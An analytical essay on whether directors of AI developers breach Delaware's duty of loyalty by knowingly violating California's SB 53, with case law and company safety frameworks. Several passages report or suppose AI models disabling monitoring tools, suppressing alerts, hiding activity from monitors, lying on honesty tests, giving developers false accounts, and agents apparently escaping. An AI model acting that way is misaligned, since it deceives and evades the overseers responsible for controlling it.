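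Boeing's directors could have said something similar. The company had four business segments, and commercial airplanes brought in about 62% of its revenue in 2017. AmerisourceBergen is an even better answer to Alphabet, because the illegal repackaging was a very small part of its business. Strine stressed that Blue Bell made a single product, but the courts in the later cases didn't require this.

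Stanford Law School goes further and argues that a diversified company may be more exposed. If ten product lines all depend on the same self-improving AI system, a failure in that system affects all ten at once. Alphabet uses its Gemini models in many products, including its search engine, so a serious flaw in the models could have wide effects. The argument is weaker for the catastrophes that SB 53 covers. If a criminal used Gemini to help make a weapon, the consequences for the victims and for Alphabet could be terrible, but people could still search the web and advertisers could still pay to reach them.

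Meson thinks that what counts as mission-critical depends on the company, citing money-laundering checks at a bank and content moderation on a social media platform. By that standard, the safety of frontier models is mission-critical at Anthropic almost by definition. An Alphabet shareholder would have to argue that it is mission-critical there too, though the number of people who use Alphabet's models would support the argument.

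A court would probably also let Alphabet's board spend a smaller share of its time on the subject. It would be less forgiving if the board spent none, since the reports could obviously go to a board committee for risk and compliance. Alphabet agreed to create that separate committee in 2025 to settle a shareholder suit over alleged antitrust violations.

### Directors who didn't look and directors who knew

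How much the "mission-critical" label matters depends on what the directors knew. Suppose again that a company releases a model before outside experts have finished the tests that its framework promises. If the directors never arranged to hear about safety testing, the label could decide the case, because directors may leave minor risks to the staff, but the lack of any reporting to the board on a mission-critical risk is itself evidence of bad faith.

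If the directors received an employee's report about the unfinished tests and did nothing, the mission-critical label would help a shareholder show that the directors noticed and understood the warning. Slights wrote that a careful observer's "gaze is fixed on the company's mission critical regulatory issues", which makes it hard for directors to say that they missed such a warning.

But shareholders also bring ignored-warnings claims over matters that have little to do with product safety. McDonald's shareholders accused its directors of ignoring signs of a culture that condoned sexual harassment. The Delaware judge Laster dismissed the claim in 2023 because the directors had responded to the warnings.

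If the directors voted for the early release after their lawyer told them it would break the law, a shareholder would hardly need the "mission-critical" label, because the board minutes would show what they knew. Stanford Law School similarly sees a bad-faith problem for a board that heard about SB 53 and ignored it, but not for one whose lawyers never told it about the law. The small fine might explain why the directors thought the violation unimportant, but it can't support a claim that they overlooked it, since they must have considered the violation to decide that the fine was worth paying.

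## When a board's decision to break the law breaches the duty of loyalty

The fourth premise of the argument against the directors is that knowingly making a company break the law is bad faith, even when it is profitable. Delaware judges have stated this rule many times since 2003, but seldom in cases that depended on it, and usually before any facts had been proved. Pollman (2019), in *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience*, found that shareholders very rarely succeed in holding directors liable for breaking the law. It therefore matters which of these statements are holdings and which are only remarks. A holding is a statement the court needed to reach its result, and it binds lower courts.

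### An unpaid telephone bill

AT&T supplied about $1.5 million of communications services for the 1968 Democratic National Convention and still hadn't collected the money by 1972. A couple who owned 200 shares sued the directors, arguing that letting the debt go amounted to an illegal campaign contribution. The trial court dismissed the suit because directors have discretion over how to collect debts.

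In *Miller v. American Telephone & Telegraph Company*, Seitz (1974) revived the suit for a federal appeals court, applying the law of New York, where AT&T was incorporated. Seitz agreed that the business judgment rule would normally protect a decision not to pursue a debt, but held that it could not protect the directors if the decision was itself illegal. Seitz relied partly on *Roth v. Robertson*, a 1909 New York case in which the manager of an amusement park had used company money to silence people who threatened to complain that the park was opening illegally on Sundays. The manager had to repay the money, even though the payments had kept the park in business.

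The holding in *Miller* is narrow. Congress had banned corporate campaign contributions partly to stop managers from spending shareholders' money on politics without their consent, and Seitz gave this as a reason for letting shareholders enforce the ban. SB 53 was written to protect the public from catastrophes, not to protect shareholders. No court found that AT&T's directors had done wrong. In a second ruling in *Miller v. American Telephone & Telegraph Company*, Bechtle (1975) dismissed the case because the directors had too little connection with Pennsylvania, where the couple had sued. The Third Circuit affirmed the dismissal in 1976.

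### How the rule reached Delaware

Delaware's modern version of the rule appeared in a footnote to *Guttman v. Huang* (2003), in which shareholders of the chipmaker Nvidia sued its directors over accounting irregularities. Strine, then a judge on the Court of Chancery, dismissed the suit. He wrote in the footnote that a director cannot "act loyally" by causing the company to violate laws that bind it, but the dismissal did not depend on this statement.

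A year later, in *Metro Communication*, Strine considered claims that the managers of a telecommunications venture had bribed officials to obtain permits. He wrote that managers may not run a business illegally "even if the fiduciary believes that the illegal activity will result in profits". That reasoning applies directly to a board that hopes to profit from a violation. Strine later described the case as holding that such bribery breaches the duty of loyalty. Because bribery is a serious crime, the case is weaker authority on a violation that carries only a civil penalty.

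The Delaware Supreme Court took up the idea in 2006, in a case about Disney's payment of $130 million in severance to an executive who had worked there for little more than a year. The court gave several examples of bad faith, including a director who "acts with the intent to violate applicable positive law". The shareholders had objected to the size of the payment, not its legality, so the court didn't need this example to decide the case, but lower courts take such remarks from the state's highest court seriously. Later that year, *Stone v. Ritter* made good faith part of the duty of loyalty, so under the two decisions an intentional violation of law is a form of disloyalty.

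Uebler quotes another statement by Strine, from 2007, that directors have no authority to turn a company into a rogue, "exposing the corporation to penalties from criminal and civil regulators". SB 53 imposes civil penalties, so this statement is closer to the example board's situation than the bribery case is.

### The explosion at Upper Big Branch

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. It was the deadliest American mining accident in 40 years. Investigators working for the state blamed three basic failures. The ventilation was too poor to stop flammable gas from building up, the company had spread too little crushed limestone to keep coal dust from igniting, and it had not maintained the water sprays that put out small fires.

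*In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (Strine, 2011) describes how, before the explosion, the company's chief executive, Don Blankenship, publicly scorned the idea that government regulators knew more than he did about mine safety. In a 2005 memo, he told mine superintendents to ignore anyone who asked them to do anything except "run coal", because "the coal pays the bills". The work they were to ignore included building overcasts, part of a mine's ventilation system. Days later, he wrote again to deny putting profits ahead of safety.

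The board had many warnings before 2010:

- In 2007 a jury awarded $2 million to a safety inspector who said that Massey had fired him for reporting violations.
- In 2008 Massey pleaded guilty to ten criminal charges over a fire that killed two miners. Nine of the charges were for willful violations of safety standards.
- In the same year it paid $20 million to settle federal claims that it had broken its water pollution permits 4,500 times.
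- Federal citations for safety violations at its mines rose every year from 2005 to 2009, when they reached 10,653, or about 29 a day.

To settle an earlier shareholder suit, the directors set up a safety committee in 2008 that had to report to the board every quarter. But they left Blankenship in charge, and the lead independent director shared his view that regulators were singling out Massey because its mines were not unionized. After the explosion, shareholders sued again, alleging that since May 2008 the directors had let the company disregard safety rules and run up nearly $27 million in assessed penalties.

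Massey had agreed to merge with a competitor, Alpha Natural Resources, which would gain control of the shareholders' derivative claims. The shareholders asked Strine to block the merger because Massey's board had not tried to get anything for the claims. To decide whether this made the merger unfair, Strine considered how strong the claims were.

In that discussion Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Delaware corporations may pursue only lawful business by lawful acts, so a director cannot be loyal to a company while "knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law". Directors who dislike a law can lobby to change it, but until it changes they must act in good faith to make sure the company tries to comply.

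Strine thought the claims would probably survive a motion to dismiss, but did not predict who would win at trial. He had little time to consider them, because he ruled on May 31, 2011, five days after the parties finished submitting the case and a day before shareholders were due to vote on the merger. The directors had evidence that Massey's rate of violations per inspection was close to the industry average. If they had honestly tried to run the mines lawfully and failed, they would win.

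Strine refused to block the merger, partly because the claims seemed to be worth little compared with the company as a whole. His decision therefore didn't depend on the ruling's most famous sentence. After the merger, the Delaware Court of Chancery put the suit on hold for five years. It dismissed the suit in 2017, in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*, because the shareholders had lost their right to sue when they gave up their Massey shares. No court ever decided whether Massey's directors had been disloyal.

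### Choosing to break the law and failing to prevent it

Pollman divides directors' responsibility for their company's lawfulness into two duties. Directors breach the duty of obedience when they choose to have the company break the law, and the duty of oversight when they fail, in bad faith, to watch for lawbreaking. The Massey shareholders alleged both breaches, accusing Blankenship of deliberately putting production ahead of the law and the independent directors of perfunctory oversight while he did so.

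According to Pollman, the two duties have converged in practice. Few oversight suits survive a motion to dismiss, and most of those that do involve either a board that had no monitoring at all or facts suggesting that the directors knowingly went along with illegal conduct.

Delaware judges now use the term "Massey claim" for a claim that directors knew the company was breaking the law and consciously put profit first. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2022) used the term in a later suit against AmerisourceBergen over its opioid sales, and credited it to the court's chief judge, McCormick. In *Ontario Provincial Council of Carpenters' Pension Trust Fund v. Walton*, a case about Walmart's opioid sales, Laster (2023) distinguished Massey claims from the two kinds of oversight claim.

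Shareholders alleged that Walmart's directors knowingly let the company fail to comply fully with its settlement with the Drug Enforcement Administration. According to Skadden's *Caremark Developments* (2024), Laster found a plausible motive because full compliance would have cost money and taken resources from other projects. Laster let the claim continue, and the case ended in a $123 million settlement (Montgomery, *Walmart, Execs Settle Chancery Opioid Suit For $123M*, 2024).

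A board's vote to break the law and pay the fine is a failure of obedience rather than oversight. The Walmart shareholders had to ask a judge to infer a decision from a long pattern of conduct, but the AI company's minutes would record the decision. The usual defenses to an oversight claim would not help its directors. Evidence that they had a safety committee, good reports from managers and a prompt warning from their lawyer would only confirm that they knew they were voting to break the law.

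The Delaware Supreme Court supported Massey claims in December 2023, in the AmerisourceBergen opioid case. The Court of Chancery had found the shareholders' claims well pleaded but dismissed them because a West Virginia court had since found that the company's controls on opioid sales were lawful. The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal. It agreed that the claims were well pleaded and quoted Strine's sentence about law breakers.

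| Case | What the court was deciding | Status of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| *Miller* (1974) | Whether to revive a suit, under New York law | Holding |
| *Guttman* (2003) | Whether to dismiss a suit over accounting | Remark in a footnote |
| *Metro* (2004) | Whether to dismiss claims that included bribery | Holding, by Strine's later account |
| *Disney* (2006) | Who should win after a trial over severance pay | Remark |
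| *Massey* (2011) | Whether to block a merger | Remark |
| Walmart (April 2023) | Whether to dismiss an opioid suit | Holding that the claim could continue |
| AmerisourceBergen (December 2023) | Whether to revive an opioid suit | Holding that the claim could continue |

H2O's *Violations of the Law* says Delaware courts have "repeatedly and unequivocally ruled" that directors who adopt a policy of lawbreaking are disloyal. "Repeatedly" is fair, but "ruled" is too strong for *Guttman* or *Massey*. Much of the rule also comes from two judges. Strine wrote *Guttman*, *Metro* and *Massey*, and Laster wrote the Walmart decision and the Court of Chancery's decision in the AmerisourceBergen case. The Supreme Court's support in 2023 makes it much less likely that another judge would abandon the rule. But it settles only that shareholders can bring such a claim, not what they would have to prove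 at trial or what excuses a court would accept.

### Why the business judgment rule does not apply

According to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery sets out reasons why DEA pact dispenser duty charges passed pre-suit* (2023), the court in the Walmart case said directors cannot "make a business judgment to cause or allow the corporation to break the law". The business judgment rule presumes that directors acted in good faith, and deliberately breaking the law contradicts that presumption.

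Illegal acts are also beyond the company's powers, and Pace (2020) explains in *Rogue Corporations* that the directors' authority extends no further than the company's. Judges usually defer to directors because directors generally know more about business than judges do, but directors have no special insight into whether their company should obey a statute.

When the business judgment rule doesn't apply because directors have a conflict of interest, Delaware courts often ask whether the deal was entirely fair to the company. Pollman points out that courts don't apply this test to illegal acts. They look at what the directors intended and knew, because the issue is not how the directors treated the company. A developer's board could not defend its vote for an early release by showing that the release earned far more than the fine cost.

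Courts still defer to directors on how to comply. Laster called the steps a company takes to meet its legal obligations "inherently and ultimately business decisions", which the business judgment rule generally protects. If a framework promises tests by outside experts, the board may hire the cheapest experts who meet the description, but it may not decide to do without outside experts.

### Cannabis companies and everyday violations

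In Allen Matkins' *What Vice Chancellor Strine Got Wrong In Massey Energy Co*, the lawyer Keith Bishop objects that Delaware plainly does charter law breakers. A California court noted in 2025 that cannabis was illegal under federal law in every state, yet some Delaware corporations sell it. Delaware's rule can't be limited to state laws, since the Massey case concerned federal ones. Bishop asks how other directors are to know which laws count if the directors of a cannabis company may run the business it was formed for.

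Bishop is right that Strine's sentence is too broad. Delaware itself legalized recreational cannabis in 2023, and its judges are unlikely to call every director in the industry disloyal. They could treat cannabis as a special case, because investors in these companies know what they are buying and federal authorities have largely tolerated sellers that follow state law. Some of the American Law Institute's exceptions rest on similar reasoning. A frontier developer could not rely on this reasoning, since it can run its whole business without breaking SB 53. But Delaware's courts do not appear to have adopted this approach or any other, so Bishop's question about which laws count remains open.

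Bishop also objects that laws are so numerous and complex that most companies cannot obey all of them. That would be a serious problem if every violation made the directors disloyal. But the duty in *Massey* is to make a good-faith effort to have the company comply, and directors can meet it even if employees break the rules, as the directors in *Stone* did.

It is harder to judge a board that knows about dozens of violations and can't fix them all at once. The board is trying to comply if it fixes the most dangerous violations first and works through the rest. But if it leaves some alone because paying the fines is cheaper, it has made the kind of choice that the Walmart shareholders alleged. Outsiders can have trouble telling slow progress from a decision to do nothing for months, so the board's records would matter a great deal.

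### How directors can be disloyal while making money

Disloyalty usually means betraying someone for your own benefit. The directors in the example take nothing for themselves and expect the shareholders to profit. The law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Melvin Eisenberg have criticized the idea that such directors are disloyal.

In *The New Concept of Loyalty in Corporate Law*, Gold answers that loyalty also has a broader everyday meaning: being "true" to someone. A person who lies to a friend for the friend's own good may be devoted and still betray the friendship. Similarly, Gold argues, directors must respect the decisions that belong to the company and its shareholders, and may not enrich them through deceit or broken promises.

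This works well for directors who lie to shareholders, but it is less convincing for lawbreaking, because the shareholders may approve. If every shareholder in a developer voted for the early release, it would be hard to say that the directors had betrayed any of them.

Strine and three co-authors gave a different answer in *Loyalty's Core Demand* (2010), which Pace quotes. They argued that society allows a company to exist in return for a promise to do only lawful business, so directors who make it a "lawless rogue" are disloyal to the company itself, even if every shareholder approves. But if the promise was made to society, the real victim seems to be the public, and it is odd to call the wrong disloyalty to the company.

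Pollman largely accepts that the duty to obey the law exists for the public's benefit. On this account, the duty protects society and helps make corporate law legitimate. Courts place it within the duty of loyalty, which companies cannot waive, so that courts can still act in the worst cases. This seems the best account because it explains why profit is no defense.

It also leaves shareholders, who may have gained from the violation, to enforce a duty that exists for other people. Pace objects on democratic grounds that this lets someone other than the injured party sue. A board could make that argument to a legislature, but it would probably fail in a Delaware court after *Disney* and *Stone*.

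### Whether directors could justify a knowing violation

Uebler thinks a knowing violation should only create a presumption of bad faith, rather than always count as a breach of the duty of loyalty. Pace reads the Delaware cases as stricter, so that a board automatically breaches its duty if it directs the company to break the law. But Pace thinks such a rule is probably too harsh, and wants the legislature to clarify it. Bainbridge argued in 2006 that the illegality of a decision should not by itself make directors liable.

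The difference between an automatic rule and a presumption of disloyalty matters most when directors had a motive other than profit. Shareholders of the banana company Chiquita accused its directors of approving millions of dollars in payments to Colombian terrorist groups even though they knew the payments were a federal crime. The company replied that refusing to pay would have put its employees' lives at risk. In 2018 the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods stopped selling long guns to people aged 18 to 20, and soon faced a lawsuit under Michigan's ban on age discrimination. If its directors had known that the policy was illegal, an automatic rule would treat them as being as disloyal as directors who ignored mine safety for money, while a presumption would let them explain their reasons.

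Delaware's cases don't clearly settle whether an intent to break the law always proves bad faith. In *Disney*, the court wrote that a lack of good faith "may be shown" by an intent to violate the law, which could mean that the intent is conclusive or that it is only evidence. Strine's wording in *Massey* leaves less room for the second reading, and Pollman reads Delaware law as requiring obedience without exceptions.

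Even under Uebler's approach, the directors who voted for an early release would need a better reason than profit. Beating a competitor to market is a commercial motive, and under *Metro* and *Massey*, profit is no excuse for breaking the law. The directors might say that they acted for safety, because a less careful company would otherwise have taken the lead. Anthropic has made a similar argument about the dangers of pausing alone. That argument would be a weak defense to breaking the law, however, because the board could have amended the framework before the release. Directors who chose to break the law when they had a lawful way to do what they thought was right would have trouble showing good faith.

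### Minor and technical breaches

No Delaware decision appears to exempt minor or purely technical violations from the rule. The closest statement is in a 2023 ruling on a shareholder suit against Facebook's directors. Facebook had agreed with the Federal Trade Commission to adopt procedures to keep outside companies from reaching certain user data. The shareholders alleged that, to make money, it instead gave business partners access to the data.

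Skadden reports that the court let the suit continue, observing that the shareholders had alleged wrongdoing on "a truly colossal scale" rather than "isolated" or "immaterial violations". The court didn't have to decide whether a small violation would be enough, though its wording might imply that it would not. The court also warned that a company may not break the law on the theory that "it's not likely to come back to haunt us", which is close to the reasoning of a board that counts on the attorney general not suing.

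The number of violations also matters as evidence, because a single violation could easily be a mistake, while hundreds suggest that someone decided to break the law. If a recorded vote shows that the board chose to break the law, one violation should in principle be enough to breach the duty of loyalty. But the Massey claims that have survived involved long patterns of alleged illegality, so a case about one early release would test whether a single violation is enough.

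Companies constantly weigh the benefits of minor violations, such as double-parking, against the likely penalties. In *Duty of Obedience*, Palmiter (2011) suggests that courts might defer to a reasonable decision to accept such risks, but not to directors who defy "a clear, compelling legal command". This proposal is not Delaware law, though it probably matches how many judges would react.

Suppose a developer's directors let the staff file a quarterly risk summary three days late so the staff can finish investigating a dangerous incident. Strine's rule, read literally, covers this decision because the directors knowingly allowed a violation. But Strine also wrote that directors have "no room to flout the law", and few people would call a short delay for safety flouting it. The company would probably lose nothing, so shareholders would have little reason to sue.

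Skipping a promised test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is much more serious. Directors might still call it a technical breach because the company chose to make the promise and no statute requires that particular test, but the Facebook and Walmart cases suggest that this argument would fail. In both, the court let shareholders pursue claims that directors had knowingly disregarded commitments specific to their company. Those commitments came from settlements with regulators, and defying a regulator after an earlier dispute may look worse than violating a company's own framework. But SB 53 makes the framework binding too, so a specific promise to finish the test before release is a clear legal obligation.

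## When a violation is knowing

The second and third premises of the argument against the directors are that they know their plan breaches a legal duty and that they adopt it anyway. The company can owe a penalty even if neither is true, but a claim that directors knowingly broke the law depends on what they themselves knew. The company could therefore owe $1 million for an early release without its directors owing anything.

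In Delaware, a shareholder who makes this claim has to show that:

- the law imposed a requirement clear enough for directors to know what it demanded
- the company did something that breached the requirement
- the directors knew about both, and understood that the conduct broke the law.

The last point is usually the hardest to prove, because a director may know a rule and know what the company does, yet honestly believe that the rule allows it. Sometimes minutes or emails prove what the directors understood. Without them, the shareholder has to ask a judge to infer it, which is harder still under Nevada's test of knowledge.

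### The broker that promised to absorb losses

The most useful Delaware case on drawing that inference concerns FXCM, an online broker through which ordinary people bet on exchange rates. An American customer could hold a position worth 50 times their deposit, so a 2% move in the wrong direction wiped out the deposit, and any further loss left the customer in debt. FXCM advertised that it would not collect the debt, and its US website told customers they could not lose more than they deposited.

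In 2010 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these brokers, adopted a rule that barred them from promising to limit customers' losses. In January 2015 the Swiss franc jumped against the euro, and many customers lost more than they had deposited. FXCM absorbed the losses and had to borrow on harsh terms, and its shares fell 87%. A shareholder sued the directors, partly for letting the company build its business on breaking the CFTC's rule.

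Glasscock (2017), in *Kandell v. Niv*, allowed that claim to proceed even though no lawyer had told the directors that the policy was illegal and the CFTC did not sue over it until August 2016. Glasscock inferred that the directors knew of the rule because the company's annual reports, which they signed, listed it as a risk, and that they knew of the policy because FXCM used it to attract retail customers, who brought in about three-quarters of its trading revenue. The rule was so plainly worded that directors who knew of both had probably seen the conflict.

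The directors replied that FXCM had never guaranteed anyone against loss and had only promised not to collect a debt. The regulator had also left the policy alone for years while the company advertised it. *Derivative Suits and Unlawful Business Practices* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) comments that such openness might suggest innocence, since few businesses would advertise conduct they knew to be illegal. Glasscock agreed that the openness was evidence against a knowing violation, but at that stage he had to draw reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favor. He added that the directors might well win once the court had heard the evidence.

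The law firm note *Kandell v. NIV* (Morris James, 2017) reduces the test to a clear law and an illegal practice that the board knows well. Glasscock was more cautious, calling the facts "highly unusual" because FXCM's business model allegedly depended on a clear violation. If the law had been more complex and less important to the company's profits, or the policy more ambiguous, he would have wanted some further sign that the directors knew. *Are Directors Liable if Their Company Violates the Law?* (Dudderar and Iqbal, 2017) similarly describes the alleged conduct as unusually egregious.

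Directors of an AI developer would struggle to deny knowing that their company has a framework, since the company wrote it and posts it on its website. But they might not know every promise in it, and Glasscock thought it would be "perverse" to assume that directors know every rule affecting their company. A single early release is also much less conspicuous than a business model. A shareholder with only the framework and the release date would probably fail to show that the directors knew of the violation. It would be easy to infer that they knew if board papers quoted the promise and reported the test as unfinished.

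### Boards that believed they were right

Competition authorities in several countries accused the chipmaker Qualcomm of abusing its power over mobile phone technology, and in 2015 it agreed to pay China $975 million. Shareholders argued in *Melbourne Municipal Firefighters' Pension Trust Fund v. Jacobs* (2016) that earlier rulings abroad had warned the directors that the company was breaking the law. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, and the state's Supreme Court affirmed.

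Glasscock contrasted FXCM's case with Qualcomm's. The shareholders' own complaint acknowledged that Qualcomm's board had consistently considered the company's practices lawful, tried to persuade officials of this, and appealed. Glasscock thought the law should not punish directors just because a regulator rejects a "rationally compliant, if ultimately unavailing, position". Even a very large penalty doesn't prove that the directors expected to lose.

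A knowing violation also requires that someone broke a law. Fox Rothschild's *Demand Not Excused When Best Practices Not Followed* describes *Wilkin v. Narachi* (2018), in which a shareholder accused a drug company's directors of deliberately breaking regulations and confidentiality obligations. Judge Montgomery-Reeves found that the shareholder was trying to allege "knowing and intentional violations of the law without any violation of the law". Falling short of best practice was not enough to show a knowing violation. A developer that departs from a purely voluntary safety policy, rather than from its statutory framework, is in a similar position to those directors, provided it doesn't mislead anyone about the change.

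Directors often learn what the law requires from lawyers, and section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely on expert advice in good faith. They must reasonably believe that the subject is within the adviser's competence, and the company must have chosen the adviser with reasonable care. If a competent lawyer who knew all the relevant facts told a board that a release complied with the framework, a shareholder would struggle to show that the directors knew otherwise.

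This protection covers only the advice the lawyer gave. In the early-release example, the directors can rely on their lawyer's figure for the maximum penalty, but the same lawyer told them the release would break the law. Directors who cite legal advice in their defense usually have to disclose it, including any doubts the lawyer expressed in an email.

### Six board decisions

The hypothetical decisions below are in rough order from the clearest case to the most doubtful, except the last, which depends on current federal law.

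| Decision | How clear is the duty? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Skip a required report because the fine is cheaper | Very clear | Knowing violation |
| Release a model before an assessment that the framework requires | Clear, if the framework names the assessment | Knowing violation, if the directors know it is unfinished |
| Let an understaffed team file late after warnings | Very clear | Oversight failure at most, unless the board chose the delay |
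| Follow a reading of vague language that counsel calls arguable | Unclear | Not knowing, if the directors honestly accept the reading |
| Leave an incident unreported because experts disagree about its classification | Depends on a difficult judgment | Not knowing, if the directors make an honest inquiry |
| Refuse to comply because federal law supposedly overrides SB 53 | Clear, unless federal law applies | Probably knowing as of December 2026 |

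Suppose an assessment of a developer's internal use of its models finds that one of them can hide its activity from monitors. SB 53 requires the company to send California a summary. The directors fear a leak and vote to send nothing, noting in the minutes that a fine would cost less than the bad publicity. No plausible reading of the statute makes this lawful. Their fear of publicity is also a poor excuse, because the act, in AGORA's copy, exempts these summaries from California's public records law.

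The early release is nearly as clear a case if the framework names the assessment and the directors know that it is unfinished. After *Kandell*, a shareholder might not need to show that a lawyer warned them. If managers falsely told the board that the experts had finished, the directors would not have known of the breach. A director who missed the problem by not reading the board papers might have been careless, but would not have committed a knowing violation.

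The late filing is different because the directors don't want it to happen. Suppose two employees prepare all of a developer's filings and have already missed one deadline. The head of compliance warns the board that they will probably miss the next. The directors approve two new hires, who arrive too late to prevent another late filing. The directors foresaw a violation, but they also tried to prevent it, so even an oversight claim would probably fail. The claim would be stronger if they had done nothing, though the shareholder would still have to show bad faith rather than poor management. If the board refused to hire anyone because it preferred to pay the fines, the case would be much like that of the skipped report.

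The California Attorney General's complaint over the Hugging Face attack alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. The state may not have to prove whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them, because some of its unfair competition claims don't require intent. A shareholder suing the directors would have to prove that the signs were ignored and that they had reached the board, perhaps through the quarterly employee reports.

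Suppose the framework makes a vague promise to add safeguards if a new model is "significantly" better at finding software flaws. The new model finds 30% more flaws than the last one. The company's lawyers advise that it can argue 30% is not significant, but that a court might disagree. The directors accept the argument and release the model without the safeguards. They know they may be wrong, which is different from knowing they are breaking the law.

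Delaware courts have not said how confident the lawyer must be. If the lawyer called the argument possible but very weak, and the directors adopted it only because the fine was small, a judge might doubt that they believed it. The board's past practice would help show whether they did. For example, a board that had treated a 20% improvement as significant a year earlier would have trouble explaining why 30% was not.

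An incident can be hard to classify even when everyone agrees on what happened. A model doing routine programming inside the company might turn off a monitoring tool and then give its developers a false account of what it did. The event is reportable if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test meant to provoke it. The safety team might think the event meets this standard, while the security team thinks the model was clumsily trying to finish its task. Something like this has already happened. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

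If the directors hear from both teams, take legal advice and decide in good faith not to report the event, they have not knowingly broken the law, even if the attorney general later disagrees. But if they stop the investigation because they expect it to show the event is reportable, a court could find that they consciously disregarded the duty to report. The safer course is to report within the 15 days and explain the uncertainty. SB 53 lets a developer amend a report when it learns more, and incident reports are exempt from the public records law.

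The Hugging Face attack raised a similar question of classification. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is disputable, because the exclusion applies only to deception in a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. But the state itself concluded that the event fell below the reporting threshold. A board that reached the same conclusion in good faith could hardly have known it was wrong.

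### Refusing to comply because of federal law

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law. Directors who honestly believe that Congress has preempted SB 53 don't think they are breaking a law that binds them. To make that belief credible, they would need to point to a federal law that preempts SB 53, and Congress had not passed one by early December 2026.

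Congress has considered several proposals to preempt state AI laws. The White House recommended such legislation in March (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

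A draft bill doesn't preempt state law. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws doesn't either, because a president cannot repeal a state statute by order. A board that now refuses to comply on this ground is probably predicting what Congress will do, while knowing that SB 53 applies in the meantime. The refusal might save the company money, since a ban on enforcement could stop California from collecting penalties for three years, but the ban would not change what the directors knew when they voted.

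The answer could change if Congress passed a law with unclear boundaries. If the House draft became law, a developer could argue that SB 53's framework requirement "targets the development of AI models", and California could reply that much of SB 53 concerns public disclosure. Directors who refused to comply based on a careful legal opinion would then resemble Qualcomm's board. Their case would be even stronger if they announced their position and asked a court to rule on it. If they kept their refusal secret and produced the opinion only after the state sued, a judge would have more reason to suspect it was an excuse.

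### Precise promises and vague ones

Knowing violations are much easier to prove under some published frameworks than others. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework with an unusually precise limit: it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports in the Midas Project's newsletter that a week later xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. If a developer did this under SB 53, directors who had seen both numbers would need to find that exception in the framework to deny a knowing violation.

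Gallagher contrasts this with Anthropic's framework for SB 53, which defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it is so easy to follow. The same vagueness would protect Anthropic's directors, since they cannot knowingly violate a commitment the company has not made.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53, is precise in some places and vague in others. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough. But deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold involves "a holistic judgment", and OpenAI uses its risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Directors who released a model after their staff had judged its risk unacceptable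 would know they were breaking the commitment. If staff had judged the risk acceptable, it would be much harder to prove that the directors knew this judgment was wrong.

Demanding promises seem to be rare. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks on four aspects of risk management, and the median score on each was between 16% and 21%.

Even a precise promise leaves room to argue about the facts. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, has said that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. But if any company's framework requires a costly delay once a model reaches some level of ability, its directors have a reason to welcome test results just below that level. A shareholder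 would then have to show that the directors didn't believe the results.

If the attorney general sued a company over an ambiguous promise, a court might borrow a rule from contract law and read the wording against the company that wrote it. That could make the company liable, but it would not show that its directors had understood the promise the way the court did.

### The Midas Project's allegations

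The Midas Project's February accusation against OpenAI, over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, is mainly about the meaning of a commitment in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk, such as this one, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The watchdog alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

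OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI had concluded from tests and the judgment of its internal experts that the model lacked this independence, though it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

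Even if Calvin is right about the wording, this would be a difficult case to bring against OpenAI's directors. The company published its interpretation when it released the model, which suggests that it was willing to defend that interpretation. The timing is less helpful to OpenAI, because it could have amended any unclear wording in the framework before the release. Internal messages might show that employees had always understood the safeguards to be mandatory, but a shareholder would still have to prove that the directors knew this.

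The Midas Project's September allegation has a firmer basis. Forlini reports that OpenAI's new framework calls for assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI published no tiers for the three releases that followed, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Instead, it published assessments under the Preparedness Framework, which does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

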